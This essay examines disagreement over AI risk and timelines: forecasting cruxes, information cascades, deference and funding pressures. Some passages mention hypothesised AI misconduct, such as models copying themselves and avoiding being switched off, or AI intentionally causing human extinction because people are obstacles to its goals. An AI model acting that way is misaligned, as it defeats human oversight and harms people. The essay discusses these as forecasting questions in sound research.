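This pattern has at least two explanations. Reading about AI safety may make people worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about it. The adversarial collaboration is evidence against the first explanation. Its sceptics read a lot and could explain the case for concern, but their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. However, most of them were superforecasters who had already considered the question and settled on a low number. A machine-learning researcher who has never thought about it might change their estimate more. A better test would be to recruit researchers like those in Field's survey, give half of them the reading, and ask everyone for estimates before and after.

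### What short-term evidence could settle

The participants and the team came up with about 250 candidate cruxes. They turned the best of these into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, nearly all about events up to 2030, and gave four questions about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be after a "yes". The team could then work out the figure for a "no", because a consistent person's estimates must fit this equation:

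P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe if no).

A question is a good crux for one person if the answer would change her estimate a lot and she can't already guess it. It is a good crux for a pair if the answer should bring their estimates closer together.

The best question for bringing pairs together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The team used aliases for participants, and the pair in the middle of the ranking for this question were Blake and Yael.

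| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A "yes" would push them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react, while a "no" would bring them closer. The team combined Yael's and Blake's probabilities of a "yes" into one of about 22.2%, so the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure of disagreement, by which the question closes 5.35% of the gap.

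Even this small gain depends on whose probabilities one uses. Yael puts the probability of a "yes" at 31.5%, and on her numbers her estimate afterwards will average 22.9%, the same as it is now. If she expected it to end up lower, she should lower it today. Blake thinks a "no" is more likely than Yael does, and on Blake's numbers her estimate will fall to about 21.1% on average. So Blake expects the evidence to move Yael a little closer to Blake's view, while Yael expects the gap to stay the same.

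The same logic limits how far the sceptics could expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise her estimate to 1%. The median sceptic said that a "yes" on the METR question would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, but gave a "yes" only a 1% chance. Sceptics can be willing to change their minds and still look immovable on this measure, because they don't expect to see the evidence that would change them.

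Each side also paid most attention to its own experts. The best short-term question for the sceptics was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, one of them Rohin Shah, would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their estimates at all. Both sides thought the researchers were unlikely to halve their estimates, and a "no" would make the concerned group more worried, so resolving the question would probably widen the gap.

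Several popular topics were almost useless as cruxes. Learning whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year up to 2030, or whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release, would not change the median estimate in either group. The wording of the questions may be part of the reason. The team also never asked how people would react to several surprises at once. Several bad signs together might change a sceptic's estimate much more than one would, so events before 2030 could settle more than 5% of the disagreement.

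### The disagreement about what happens after powerful AI

The longer-range forecasts show more clearly where the two groups disagree. Participants estimated the chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. The median was 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned, so this forecast explains none of the gap between them.

The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The concerned group's median estimate was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

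The team also collected probabilities for a group of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The medians come from different people, so the columns don't add up exactly.)

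Over a thousand years, the groups nearly agree, but the sceptics expect trouble later and more gradually. When the team asked why, some said a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Others pointed to the difficulty of building good robots, or the time companies take to adopt anything new. The sceptics gave a median chance of 20.4% that someone would develop powerful AI this century but nobody would deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group. One sceptic, James, said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd century or later.

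Delay explains only part of the disagreement. For extinction that an AI causes intentionally by 2100, the concerned group's median was 12% and the sceptics' was 0.02%, a ratio of 600. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17. If the sceptics were optimistic only because they expected AI to spread slowly, their estimates of both risks should be lower by roughly similar factors. The much larger ratio for intentional extinction suggests a second crux: whether advanced AI will develop goals that killing people would serve. Sceptics thought such goals possible but saw no good reason to expect them over all the others an AI might have. Concerned participants argued that people would be an obstacle to almost any ambitious goal, because they hold resources and can interfere.

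The groups approached both cruxes from different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants often started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They also trusted long theoretical arguments more. Both patterns have often occurred, so neither group could easily refute the other's starting point, and the dispute is over which pattern AI will follow.

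Some of this disagreement would make little difference to policy. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration, for example, thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises behind such disputes into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Comparing probability estimates addresses only the factual and causal ones. Two people can agree on a probability and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, or the reverse.

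### Fast and slow spread

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland also disagree with the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor about how quickly AI will change the world. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors describe AI systems that take over AI research inside a company and soon far exceed human ability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did, because people and institutions need time to reorganise their work around it.

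Late in 2025, members of both camps wrote a joint account of what they agree on. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do nearly everything people can, but that AI that capable would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it in the near future. They also accept that it may not arrive this decade, and that nobody has solved alignment.

The two sides give similar answers about what would happen if such AI came soon, but different answers about how likely that is. Much of the difference concerns whether AI can improve itself inside a laboratory without first spreading through the economy. If it can, slow adoption elsewhere does little to delay its progress. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, partly because they think developers learn a lot from how their systems fail in real use. Ege Erdil raised an economic version of this doubt in Epoch AI's newsletter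 in 2025, where he argued for timelines of several decades. AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers, so automating the researchers may speed it up by much less than the increase in their number.

Evidence is starting to come in on the first part of the fast story, the automation of coding. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland took recent evidence as a sign of faster progress and brought forward their dates for an automated coder. But Erdil or Narayanan could accept an automated coder in 2028 without giving up their main claim. They would have to reconsider if AI companies automated most of their engineering and progress then sped up sharply, without a matching increase in computing power. If AI comes to write nearly all of the code at the leading companies, that evidence could arrive within a few years.

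Evidence about how fast AI spreads through the rest of the economy will probably take longer to distinguish between the two views. Slow adoption over the next year or two would fit both *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027*, because in *AI 2027* the most important changes happen inside a company first. Until their predictions differ, people have to rely on their priors, the beliefs they held before seeing new evidence. Someone who thinks of AI as the next electricity will expect a lag of decades, while someone who thinks of it as a new kind of worker, which can be copied and can help with its own adoption, will expect a much shorter one.

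Even very fast economic growth would not settle the disagreement about danger. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median probability was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Such growth would show that the sceptics had been wrong about speed. But ten of the 22 participants said it would make them think catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Those who would be more worried saw it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while some of the others thought it would show that people had learned to control AI.

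## Telling independent judgements from borrowed ones

Agreement about timelines needs checking as much as disagreement does, because people who give the same date may all have got it from one person. A reader described a case from 2018 in a comment on Sam Clarke's EA Forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022). More than a dozen people had told the reader that AI would very soon reach a certain threshold, which they believed because a lot of smart people they trusted believed it. The reader spoke to a couple of those smart people and traced the belief back to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind.

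As the reader remembers it, Hassabis was right, and AI reached the threshold about a year later. So borrowing a view can be a good way to reach an accurate one. But anyone who counted the dozen people's views as independent judgements would have been far too confident.

### What a hundred matching estimates are worth

Suppose n people estimate a date, and their errors all have the same typical size. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the variance (the average squared error) of the group's average is one person's variance divided by n. If the errors are correlated, they cancel out less. When any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is one person's variance multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. The number of independent people whose average would be equally accurate is therefore

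n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 100 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent judgements is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people count for | 100 people count for | 1,000 people count for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

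If the correlation between people's errors is ρ, a group of any size provides no more information than 1/ρ independent people would. At a correlation of 0.3, going from ten people to a thousand adds less than one independent person's worth of information.

Shared errors also make a group look more reliable than it is. Suppose each person's error has a standard deviation of ten years, and the correlation between errors is again 0.3. The shared part of the error moves everyone in the same direction, so the hundred estimates differ less than independent ones would, with a standard deviation of about 8.4 years around the group's average. An outsider who assumed independence would divide this by ten, the square root of 100, and conclude that the average was typically off by about ten months, when it is really off by about five and a half years.

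Clarke suspected that everything his community knew about timelines came from the same ten people or so. Suppose ten people think independently and each has ten followers who repeat their date exactly. Each follower then has the same error as 9 of the other 99 followers, and an error unrelated to those of the other 90. The average correlation is 9/99, or about 0.09, and the formula correctly gives 10 independent judgements. But if one thinker has 55 followers and the other nine have five each, the average correlation is about 0.32, and the formula gives only 3.1. Someone who knew who had copied whom could still get ten by counting each thinker once.

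Errors can be correlated even if nobody copies anyone else's conclusion. Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project build their forecasting models together, and in July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to one of those models. Until then, the model's mistakes could have affected everyone who relied on it. Rejecting the same people, which another commenter under Clarke's post called "anti-deference", can have a similar effect. If a whole community disregards the AI sceptic Gary Marcus because of who he is, and he is right that current methods can't lead to AGI, its members will all make the same mistake.

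The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure it for a single event that hasn't happened yet. Researchers could estimate it from many resolved short-term forecasts, but the mistakes people share about next year's test scores may differ from those they share about the arrival of AGI.

### How copying can take over

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how rational people can come to ignore their own evidence. In its simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new research method, which is initially equally likely to be good for everyone or bad for everyone. Each person gets a private signal, a piece of evidence that is right with probability p, and sees earlier people's choices but not their signals. Anyone who finds adopting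 and rejecting equally good flips a coin.

Suppose p is 60% and the method is in fact good.

1. The first person follows her signal, so everyone can work out what it was.
2. If the second person's signal agrees with the first person's choice, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he flips a coin.
3. If the first two people both adopted the method, the third adopts it whatever her signal. She knows that the first signal was favourable and that the second probably was too. Even if her own is unfavourable, the method is still about 53% likely to be good.
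4. The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted the method either way, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was and does the same, and so does everyone after him.

If the first two people both reject, they start a cascade of rejections. If they choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person starts from even odds.

The chance that the first two people both adopt the method is p(1 + p)/2, or 48%. The chance that both reject it is (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, or 28%. In the remaining 24% of cases, they choose differently and the process starts again with the next two people. The share of cascades that are wrong is therefore 28 / (48 + 28) = 36.8%. The general formula in Bikhchandani and colleagues' 1992 paper gives the same result.

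Someone who relied only on her own signal would be wrong 40% of the time, and watching a crowd of any size lowers that by only about three percentage points. If everyone could see all the signals, the majority of 101 signals would be wrong only about 2% of the time. The people in the crowd together have enough information to get the answer right, but after the first few choices, their choices stop revealing it. Two visible signals that agree would make the method about 69% likely to be good, which is stronger evidence than a thousand people all adopting it.

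Giving the first person to judge slightly better information can make the whole group less accurate. If her signal is right 61% of the time and everyone else's 60%, the second person should follow her even when his own signal disagrees. Everyone else then follows too, and the group is wrong 39% of the time, compared with 37% when everyone's signal is right 60% of the time. As a remedy, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, point to the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel. According to the Talmud, its judges voted in reverse order of seniority so that the junior judges could not simply follow the senior ones.

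The same review describes evidence of similar behaviour outside the model, including patients who turned down good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on little evidence. A public signal slightly weaker than any one person's private signal can make people consult their own evidence again, even if millions have followed the cascade. When private signals are right 75% of the time, 81% of cascades are right. If about ten extra signals become public over a thousand decisions, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 98% of the time. For AI timelines, results that everyone can check could serve as these public signals, such as whether an AI passes a test that people made forecasts about.

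### How far timelines fit the model

The model's most important assumption is that people see one another's choices but not their evidence. This assumption fits timelines badly because forecasters publish probabilities, models and long arguments, and readers often learn much more from these than which side someone took.

Sharing even a bare probability can prevent a cascade. In the example above, the first person could say "60%" instead of just adopting the method. A second person with a conflicting signal would say "50%", and the third would know what both had seen. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their 2021 review that people keep learning from one another if every change in a person's evidence changes what they do, though learning can still be very slow.

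But people round their answers. In one example from the review, people choose from a fixed set of numbers between 0% and 100%, and the penalty for a wrong answer grows with the square of the error. If the only options are 0%, 50% and 100%, someone whose evidence points to 70% does best by answering 50%, and so does someone whose evidence points to 30%. Because everyone gives the same answer, nobody learns anything from the answers. More options usually help, but when signals are right only 51% of the time, going from three options to 49 makes no difference. The options are still about two points apart, so a person who has moved one point from 50% rounds back to 50%.

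Timeline estimates tend to be round numbers. If new evidence moves a researcher's median from 2040 to late 2039, she will probably still say 2040, and her colleagues won't learn that she found anything. That is a good reason to publish a full distribution, or at least to say which way one's view is moving.

Arguments should protect a field better than numbers do, because readers can check arguments, but another commenter under Clarke's post doubted that people really do so. Someone who hears "AI is N years away because of these technical reasons" may believe that the reasons changed her mind, when she is really trusting the speaker and using the reasons as an excuse. The speaker may also not know the best counterarguments, or may leave them out. To check whether she is relying on the speaker, she can ask herself whether she could answer an obvious objection without going back to them.

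In the model, everyone knows that the later choices are copies, so the thousandth person to adopt the method is still only about 63% sure that it's good. But a real forecaster often can't tell which of her colleagues are copying. If she mistook ten people's adoption of the method for ten independent signals, each 60% reliable, she would be about 98% sure. Clarke's biggest worry was that people keep hearing the same views, mistake the repetition for extra evidence, and conclude that the community has more or less worked out the timelines question.

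Choices about work fit the model more closely than published forecasts do. A researcher either joins a project or doesn't, and outsiders can see which she chose without knowing her reasons. If several respected people join projects that only make sense if AGI comes soon, a newcomer might infer that they all have strong evidence for short timelines, when most of them may have just followed the first. Jobs, funding and status can push the newcomer in the same direction.

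### Whom people said they followed

In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, answered a survey that asked whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports that the top two answers were the respondent's own independent impression and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any of the rest. Cotra had written a report for Open Philanthropy that estimated when transformative AI would arrive by comparing AI's computing needs with those of brains and evolution.

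The next most common answers were Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Each was named about twice as often as anyone below these four. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order a little but not the overall pattern.

Some of these people's views depend on similar assumptions or arguments, so Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, her report, Karnofsky and Christiano into one cluster, Yudkowsky and MIRI into another, and Kokotajlo into his own. A respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano may have felt that she was consulting three experts, but if all three relied on the same report, she was getting less information than three independent experts would have given her.

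The survey may also have missed some of the copying. It didn't ask whom the experts deferred to, and one commenter suspected that some of the less popular experts were following the more popular ones. Respondents gave a ranking but no weights, so someone who relied almost entirely on Cotra looks the same as someone who put her barely ahead of two others. Anyone could take part, so the sample may not be typical even of the two forums. The survey took place the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it records whom people trusted then.

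The large number of people who claimed a view of their own is hard to interpret. Respondents had to decide how much thinking about a borrowed argument makes it their own. The same commenter pointed out that it's cool to say you have an inside view, so people who had one had more reason to respond. Another thought that even anonymous respondents might not admit to having none because doing so is uncomfortable, and suggested that the results showed whom people *claim* to defer to.

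It matters more whom people defer to if a few people get most of the deference. In 2022, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people were giving Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk too much weight. Earlier that year, Yudkowsky had published a very pessimistic post that contained few new arguments. The post caused a great stir, and Garfinkel couldn't imagine it having nearly as much effect if someone else had written it. He took this as evidence that Yudkowsky's beliefs influenced people separately from his arguments.

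Garfinkel then listed dramatic predictions from earlier in Yudkowsky's career that had turned out wrong or looked overconfident. As a young man, for example, Yudkowsky had believed that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers. He said from the start that he had cherry-picked the examples, and later accepted that he hadn't done enough to defend the conclusion.

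One critic replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people who never make big claims have no record to attack. The critic also warned that researchers who publish their independent impressions will make more visible mistakes than those who first average their views with everyone else's. If the field therefore defers more to the second group, people end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring, and the original thinkers lose influence. This is a good reason not to compare track records without asking what kind of estimate each person was giving. But it doesn't make the bolder estimates more accurate, and Garfinkel's complaint was about how much people trusted the numbers.

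It isn't clear whether this deference makes timelines shorter or longer. In one online exchange, a researcher objected to Kokotajlo calling dates more than 20 years away "long timelines", as if everyone agreed they were late. The researcher worried that presenting one's own view as the consensus would start information cascades. Kokotajlo agreed that cascades were a big problem, but he thought they were making timelines too long.

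His evidence included a poll attached to his 2021 post about what people could build with a trillion times more computing power. The poll asked readers for both their inside views and all-things-considered views, and he reported that the inside views gave notably shorter timelines. He also argued that short timelines carried more stigma, and that people who expected AI within 15 years often kept quiet about it. In 2026, a commenter on Ord's essay described a similar pattern in their own estimates, with a later median and a bit wider distribution after deferring to others.

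Kokotajlo called the poll weak evidence. The respondents had just read his argument for taking short timelines seriously, so some of their "inside views" may have come from him. The direction of the shift also depends on whom people compare themselves with. Someone who expects AI sooner than most people will usually shift to a later date after giving weight to their views, while a sceptic among people with short timelines will shift to an earlier one. A better measure of borrowing would be how much less the all-things-considered views varied than the inside views.

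### Saying whose view it is

Clarke suggested that people without the time to form their own view should say whom they are deferring to and how, rather than just "median 2040", and should ask others how they reached their estimates. In one of his examples, a person spent half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's framework and got a median of 2030, but doesn't know the report well enough to say whether she accepts its assumptions. Another defers to Cotra because Cotra seems to have thought about it most. A third has no independent view and doesn't know whom to defer to.

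A listener can use each of these statements to decide how much to add to her count of independent judgements. The second adds nothing if she has already heard from Cotra. The first adds a little, because the inputs are the speaker's own, but any mistake in the shared framework will affect both estimates.

Clarke's proposal works only if people answer honestly when asked. The commenter who told the Hassabis story had spent a year asking people where their timelines came from, and said hardly anyone would explain.

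Researchers can also leave deference out of their estimates altogether, as Rohin Shah did for takeoff speed in 2020. The commenter on Ord's essay similarly tries "to avoid deference cascades" by usually giving probabilities closer to their view before deference, but admits that it's hard to separate the two fully because their own views come partly from talking to many different people.

Suppose three researchers have independent impressions of 10%, 20% and 60%. They tell one another, and each moves halfway towards the group's average of 30%, which gives 20%, 25% and 45%. If they do this again, they get 25%, 27.5% and 37.5%. The range has shrunk from 50 points to 12.5, though nobody has found new evidence. A newcomer who hears only the last set of numbers will think the three largely agree, and won't know that one of them has an argument for 60%.

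An independent impression may be a worse guide to action than an estimate that takes other people's views into account. A funder who hears only "60%" might not realise that the speaker would bet at closer to 40%. The speaker can prevent this by giving both numbers, with labels, in one sentence.

TsviBT (2025), in *The problem of graceful deference*, argues that hidden deference can make a whole field fail in the same way, which is a stronger reason to declare it. When people asked him in 2016 why he was working on decision theory, he would give a long technical explanation of how it might help to control AI. He now wishes he had said that it was mainly because Yudkowsky was working on it, it seemed interesting and he knew maths. He thinks that deference to Yudkowsky was one reason the people worried about AI put too much into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not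 to build AGI.

His remedy lets people keep deferring to others, as long as they say so. If people say "I think this mainly because Yudkowsky does", listeners can respond to one man's opinion instead of what seems to be everyone's. They can also check whether he actually holds it. TsviBT makes the same argument about timelines. Most of the resources for reducing AI risk are allocated on the assumption that AGI is less than ten years away, and he thinks there is less real agreement on this than there seems to be. If people named the one or two thinkers they were following, he could criticise those thinkers' reasons directly.

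TsviBT had called Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject and had explained deference by saying that nobody can become an expert on everything. Wei Dai, who had been arguing against Yudkowsky's strategy in public for years, replied in the comments that Yudkowsky had made mistakes that seemed obvious even at the time. In Dai's view, Yudkowsky had aimed to win by building safe AI first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to race, and had thought that a small team could do it. He had also written very confidently and hadn't pushed back when people deferred to him too much. Dai argued that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have studied these questions first and formed their own judgement.

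Another reader took Dai to mean that people had deferred to the wrong person. TsviBT thought Dai was telling people not to defer at all, and replied that some deference is unavoidable, because each of these questions could take up a career and a young person just starting out can't master them all. He had told dozens of newcomers to defer less. He had picked Yudkowsky as his example because he thought people had deferred to the best strategist available and the results were still bad. Dai answered that the example was still confusing, because many of those people could and should have thought for themselves, while the essay had proposed only that they say they were deferring.

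Dai has a point about the example. If everyone in 2016 had said that they worked on decision theory because Yudkowsky did, just as many people might have kept working on it. Declaring deference corrects the count of independent opinions. It doesn't improve the borrowed opinion, but it does make that opinion easier to challenge. A critic who sees that a hundred people are relying on one man's strategy has only one set of arguments to examine, and the hundred have a reason to listen if the critic finds a mistake.

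## Social and institutional pressures towards one view

Selection and social pressure can lead a field to agree about timelines even when nobody copies an estimate or is persuaded by an argument. If funders pay only for projects that would finish within ten years, or employers hire only people who expect AGI within ten years, the people selected will agree more than the people who applied. Friends, reputations and publicity can also make people more willing to state some dates than others. These pressures are hard to document because people seldom notice that they have given in to one. Most of the evidence is testimony, often from people who have taken a side.

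### Funding

In 2019, Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in an essay called *The AI Timelines Scam* that predicting AI soon helps attract funding. Someone who asks for a large sum has to claim that the project is worth it, and an AI project is worth more if AI is possible soon, so project leaders have a financial reason to overstate how close AI is. One of her examples was the Human Brain Project. Its founder, Henry Markram, said in 2009 that scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years. The European Union later made the project one of its largest research programmes, but nobody had built the simulated brain by 2019.

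The pressure favors one view even if everyone is honest. If ten teams sincerely expect different dates and a funder backs the three with the earliest, the funded researchers will, on average, expect AI sooner than the full group of applicants did. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that a date is wrong, and Taylor's argument provides no way to work out how far to correct for it.

One researcher later complained about funders who already believe in short timelines. The researcher had talked to more than five people who fund work on existential risk, or closely related work, about enhancing human intelligence, which might take decades to produce results. All of them, the researcher reported, said it didn't matter because "timelines short". The researcher thought this consensus rested mostly on "vibes". Someone replied that people form most hard-to-check beliefs that way and often do fine.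 The researcher answered that vibes are a bad way to form beliefs about timelines, because the uncertainty is unusually large and so many decisions depend on the answer.

The funders may only have been acting on their estimates. But a funder who gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving within 15 years still gives a 30% chance that slow projects will have time to work. If several funders separately decide that the 30% isn't worth funding, slow projects get nothing. Researchers who care about them then have to leave, find other donors or describe the work as quicker than it is, and an outsider may think they have changed their minds. This account rests on one person's memory of private conversations, and the funders might have had other objections that they didn't mention.

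### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, accused Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, of letting two bad beliefs control its funding before ChatGPT came out. These were that AGI was probably 30 or more years away and that the chance of AI ruining everything was 10% or less. He remembered staff telling him that Ajeya Cotra's timelines report and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk at about 5% both represented the foundation's thinking, and that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on views like these.

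He asked people who had been there to contradict him with evidence that people with shorter timelines or higher risk estimates had controlled substantial funding, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind their views. Showing that staff could disagree in conversation was not enough.

The fullest reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* came from a researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI while Open Philanthropy was funding it. The researcher accepted a timeline of "about 30 years" and a risk of "about 10%" as a fair summary of the foundation's beliefs around 2020, but thought these beliefs made little difference to grants for technical research. The researcher argued that people almost always prefer to plan for short timelines and high risk because those scenarios are easier to influence. Another respondent said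 that many staff had median timelines under 30 years and put the risk above 10%, and that most AI safety money probably went to work aimed at short timelines and high risk. If so, the foundation's average belief was a poor guide to what it funded.

A 2021 survey gives some independent support to the claim about risk. Four Open Philanthropy staff estimated the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Their answers were 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%. That outcome is broader than Yudkowsky's "ruin", but three of the four estimates are hard to reconcile with a house view of 10% or less.

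Grantees might still have shaped their beliefs to please the foundation. The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI once asked someone at Open Philanthropy for their view on a question, but the person refused to give it because they didn't want grantees to adjust their own views to match. The researcher found this frustrating and admitted that grantees may have conformed anyway. Once Cotra's report was public, grantees could read the foundation's best-known estimate.

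Another person recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this quiet. They feared that others would hear that AI was important and rush to get involved without hearing that it was also dangerous. If this was common, public estimates were later than private ones for a strategic reason, and newcomers who read only public documents would have misjudged what insiders thought.

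The foundation did publish a report by Tom Davidson that implied shorter timelines than Cotra's, but only two months after ChatGPT came out. Someone who worked on the report said that the basic model existed by December 2021, that Davidson spent the next year adding features and responding to feedback, and that the text was more or less final well before ChatGPT. So ChatGPT can't have prompted the research. It might still have made the decision to publish easier by making short timelines more respectable, but nobody offered direct evidence about that.

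Yudkowsky also pointed to a contest in which Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. By his account, all the money went to essays that argued for longer timelines or lower risk. He suspected that professional forecasters had also sensed which kind of disagreement the foundation would welcome. A critic replied in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that the forecasters had been far more sceptical than the foundation. Cotra's 2020 report predicted that companies would spend $1 billion to train a single model in 2025. In 2022, superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and still only $300 million in 2050.

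These numbers show that the forecasters weren't repeating the foundation's own view. They don't refute Yudkowsky's accusation that the forecasters erred in the sceptical direction. But the critic had a simpler explanation, that nearly everyone underestimated AI progress in the 2020s, and noted that a separate set of commissioned forecasts had made the same mistake.

Judging by this testimony, Yudkowsky was roughly right about which beliefs people associated with Open Philanthropy, but probably wrong that those beliefs controlled its technical grants. Several of the people who defended Open Philanthropy had worked with it or received its funding, so their accounts deserve some caution. It's also too early to call the forecast dates bad. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra had forecast AI capable of making the world economy grow ten times faster, and his own median for that is still around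 2045.

### Hiring and self-selection

Barnett had been at the centre of another dispute earlier in 2025. He, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, which Besiroglu co-founded. That April they announced Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Some people in the effective altruism movement were angry because donors worried about AI risk had supported Epoch. One called Barnett a "sellout and traitor". He replied that he had never used money meant for slowing AI down to speed it up, and that Mechanize had separate funding.

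One critic of the company thought forecasting organisations should hire people with varied opinions to counter bias, but also make sure that former staff didn't "cash in on the AI boom in an acceleratory way". Another reader thought these aims contradicted each other, because people who think AI is fairly safe see little wrong with starting an AI company. An employer who screened out likely founders would therefore also screen out people with that opinion, and the organisation's forecasts would just "re-state the views you already decided were the correct ones".

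A hiring condition could affect the mix of timelines among eligible applicants even if the employer never asks about timelines. In a made-up example, 50 of 100 applicants expect AGI within ten years and 50 expect it later. The employer hires only people who promise not to start an AI company. If 40 of the first group and 15 of the second make that promise, the share with short timelines rises from 50% of all applicants to about 73% of eligible ones, without anyone changing their mind.

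The size of the effect depends on how closely the two opinions go together. Another commenter pointed out that some people expect AGI late and still think it very dangerous, or think even a small risk justifies caution. If people with long timelines were as willing to promise as everyone else, the screening wouldn't change the mix. The original critic said they had never proposed hiring only people with short timelines, and suggested choosing staff for how they behave. The reader who had seen the contradiction replied that a norm strong enough to stop a startup would also drive away non-conformists.

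Epoch doesn't seem to have screened in this way, since it employed Erdil and published his case for timelines of several decades. But the dispute shows why an organisation might be tempted to narrow its hiring.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that their critics have no standard argument or unifying text. This suggests that hiring hasn't left the AI safety community with only one line of reasoning, but it doesn't show that its members think independently. People who reach the same conclusion for many different reasons may have found several good arguments, or they may have started with the conclusion.

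Researchers' existing views also affect which colleagues they choose, before any employer selects them. In a 2020 discussion, one researcher attributed a change in the field's views to the arrival of younger people with machine-learning backgrounds, including Rohin Shah. Shah replied that neither he nor the others named had that background when they chose their research. He suspected that they had all moved into machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach. Anyone who later met them in a machine-learning group might have thought they had learned their views there.

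A self-selected group can still be right. One participant in the Open Philanthropy discussion thought that people who worry about AI risk or work in AI are overrepresented on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and wasn't surprised that the sites' AI forecasts might be better than the superforecasters'. People who expect fast progress may join such sites because they have been following AI closely.

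### Status and friendship

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has described pressure from respectable opinion and from friends. He wrote that he had once discounted MIRI's ideas partly because so few people accepted them, and that he had assumed qualified critics would have strong counterarguments. By 2016, he took AI risk much more seriously, and he named Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt as the technical advisers he had talked to most about it. All three were close friends of his. He warned that they were relatively junior and not representative of researchers, and that relying too heavily on their thinking was risky.

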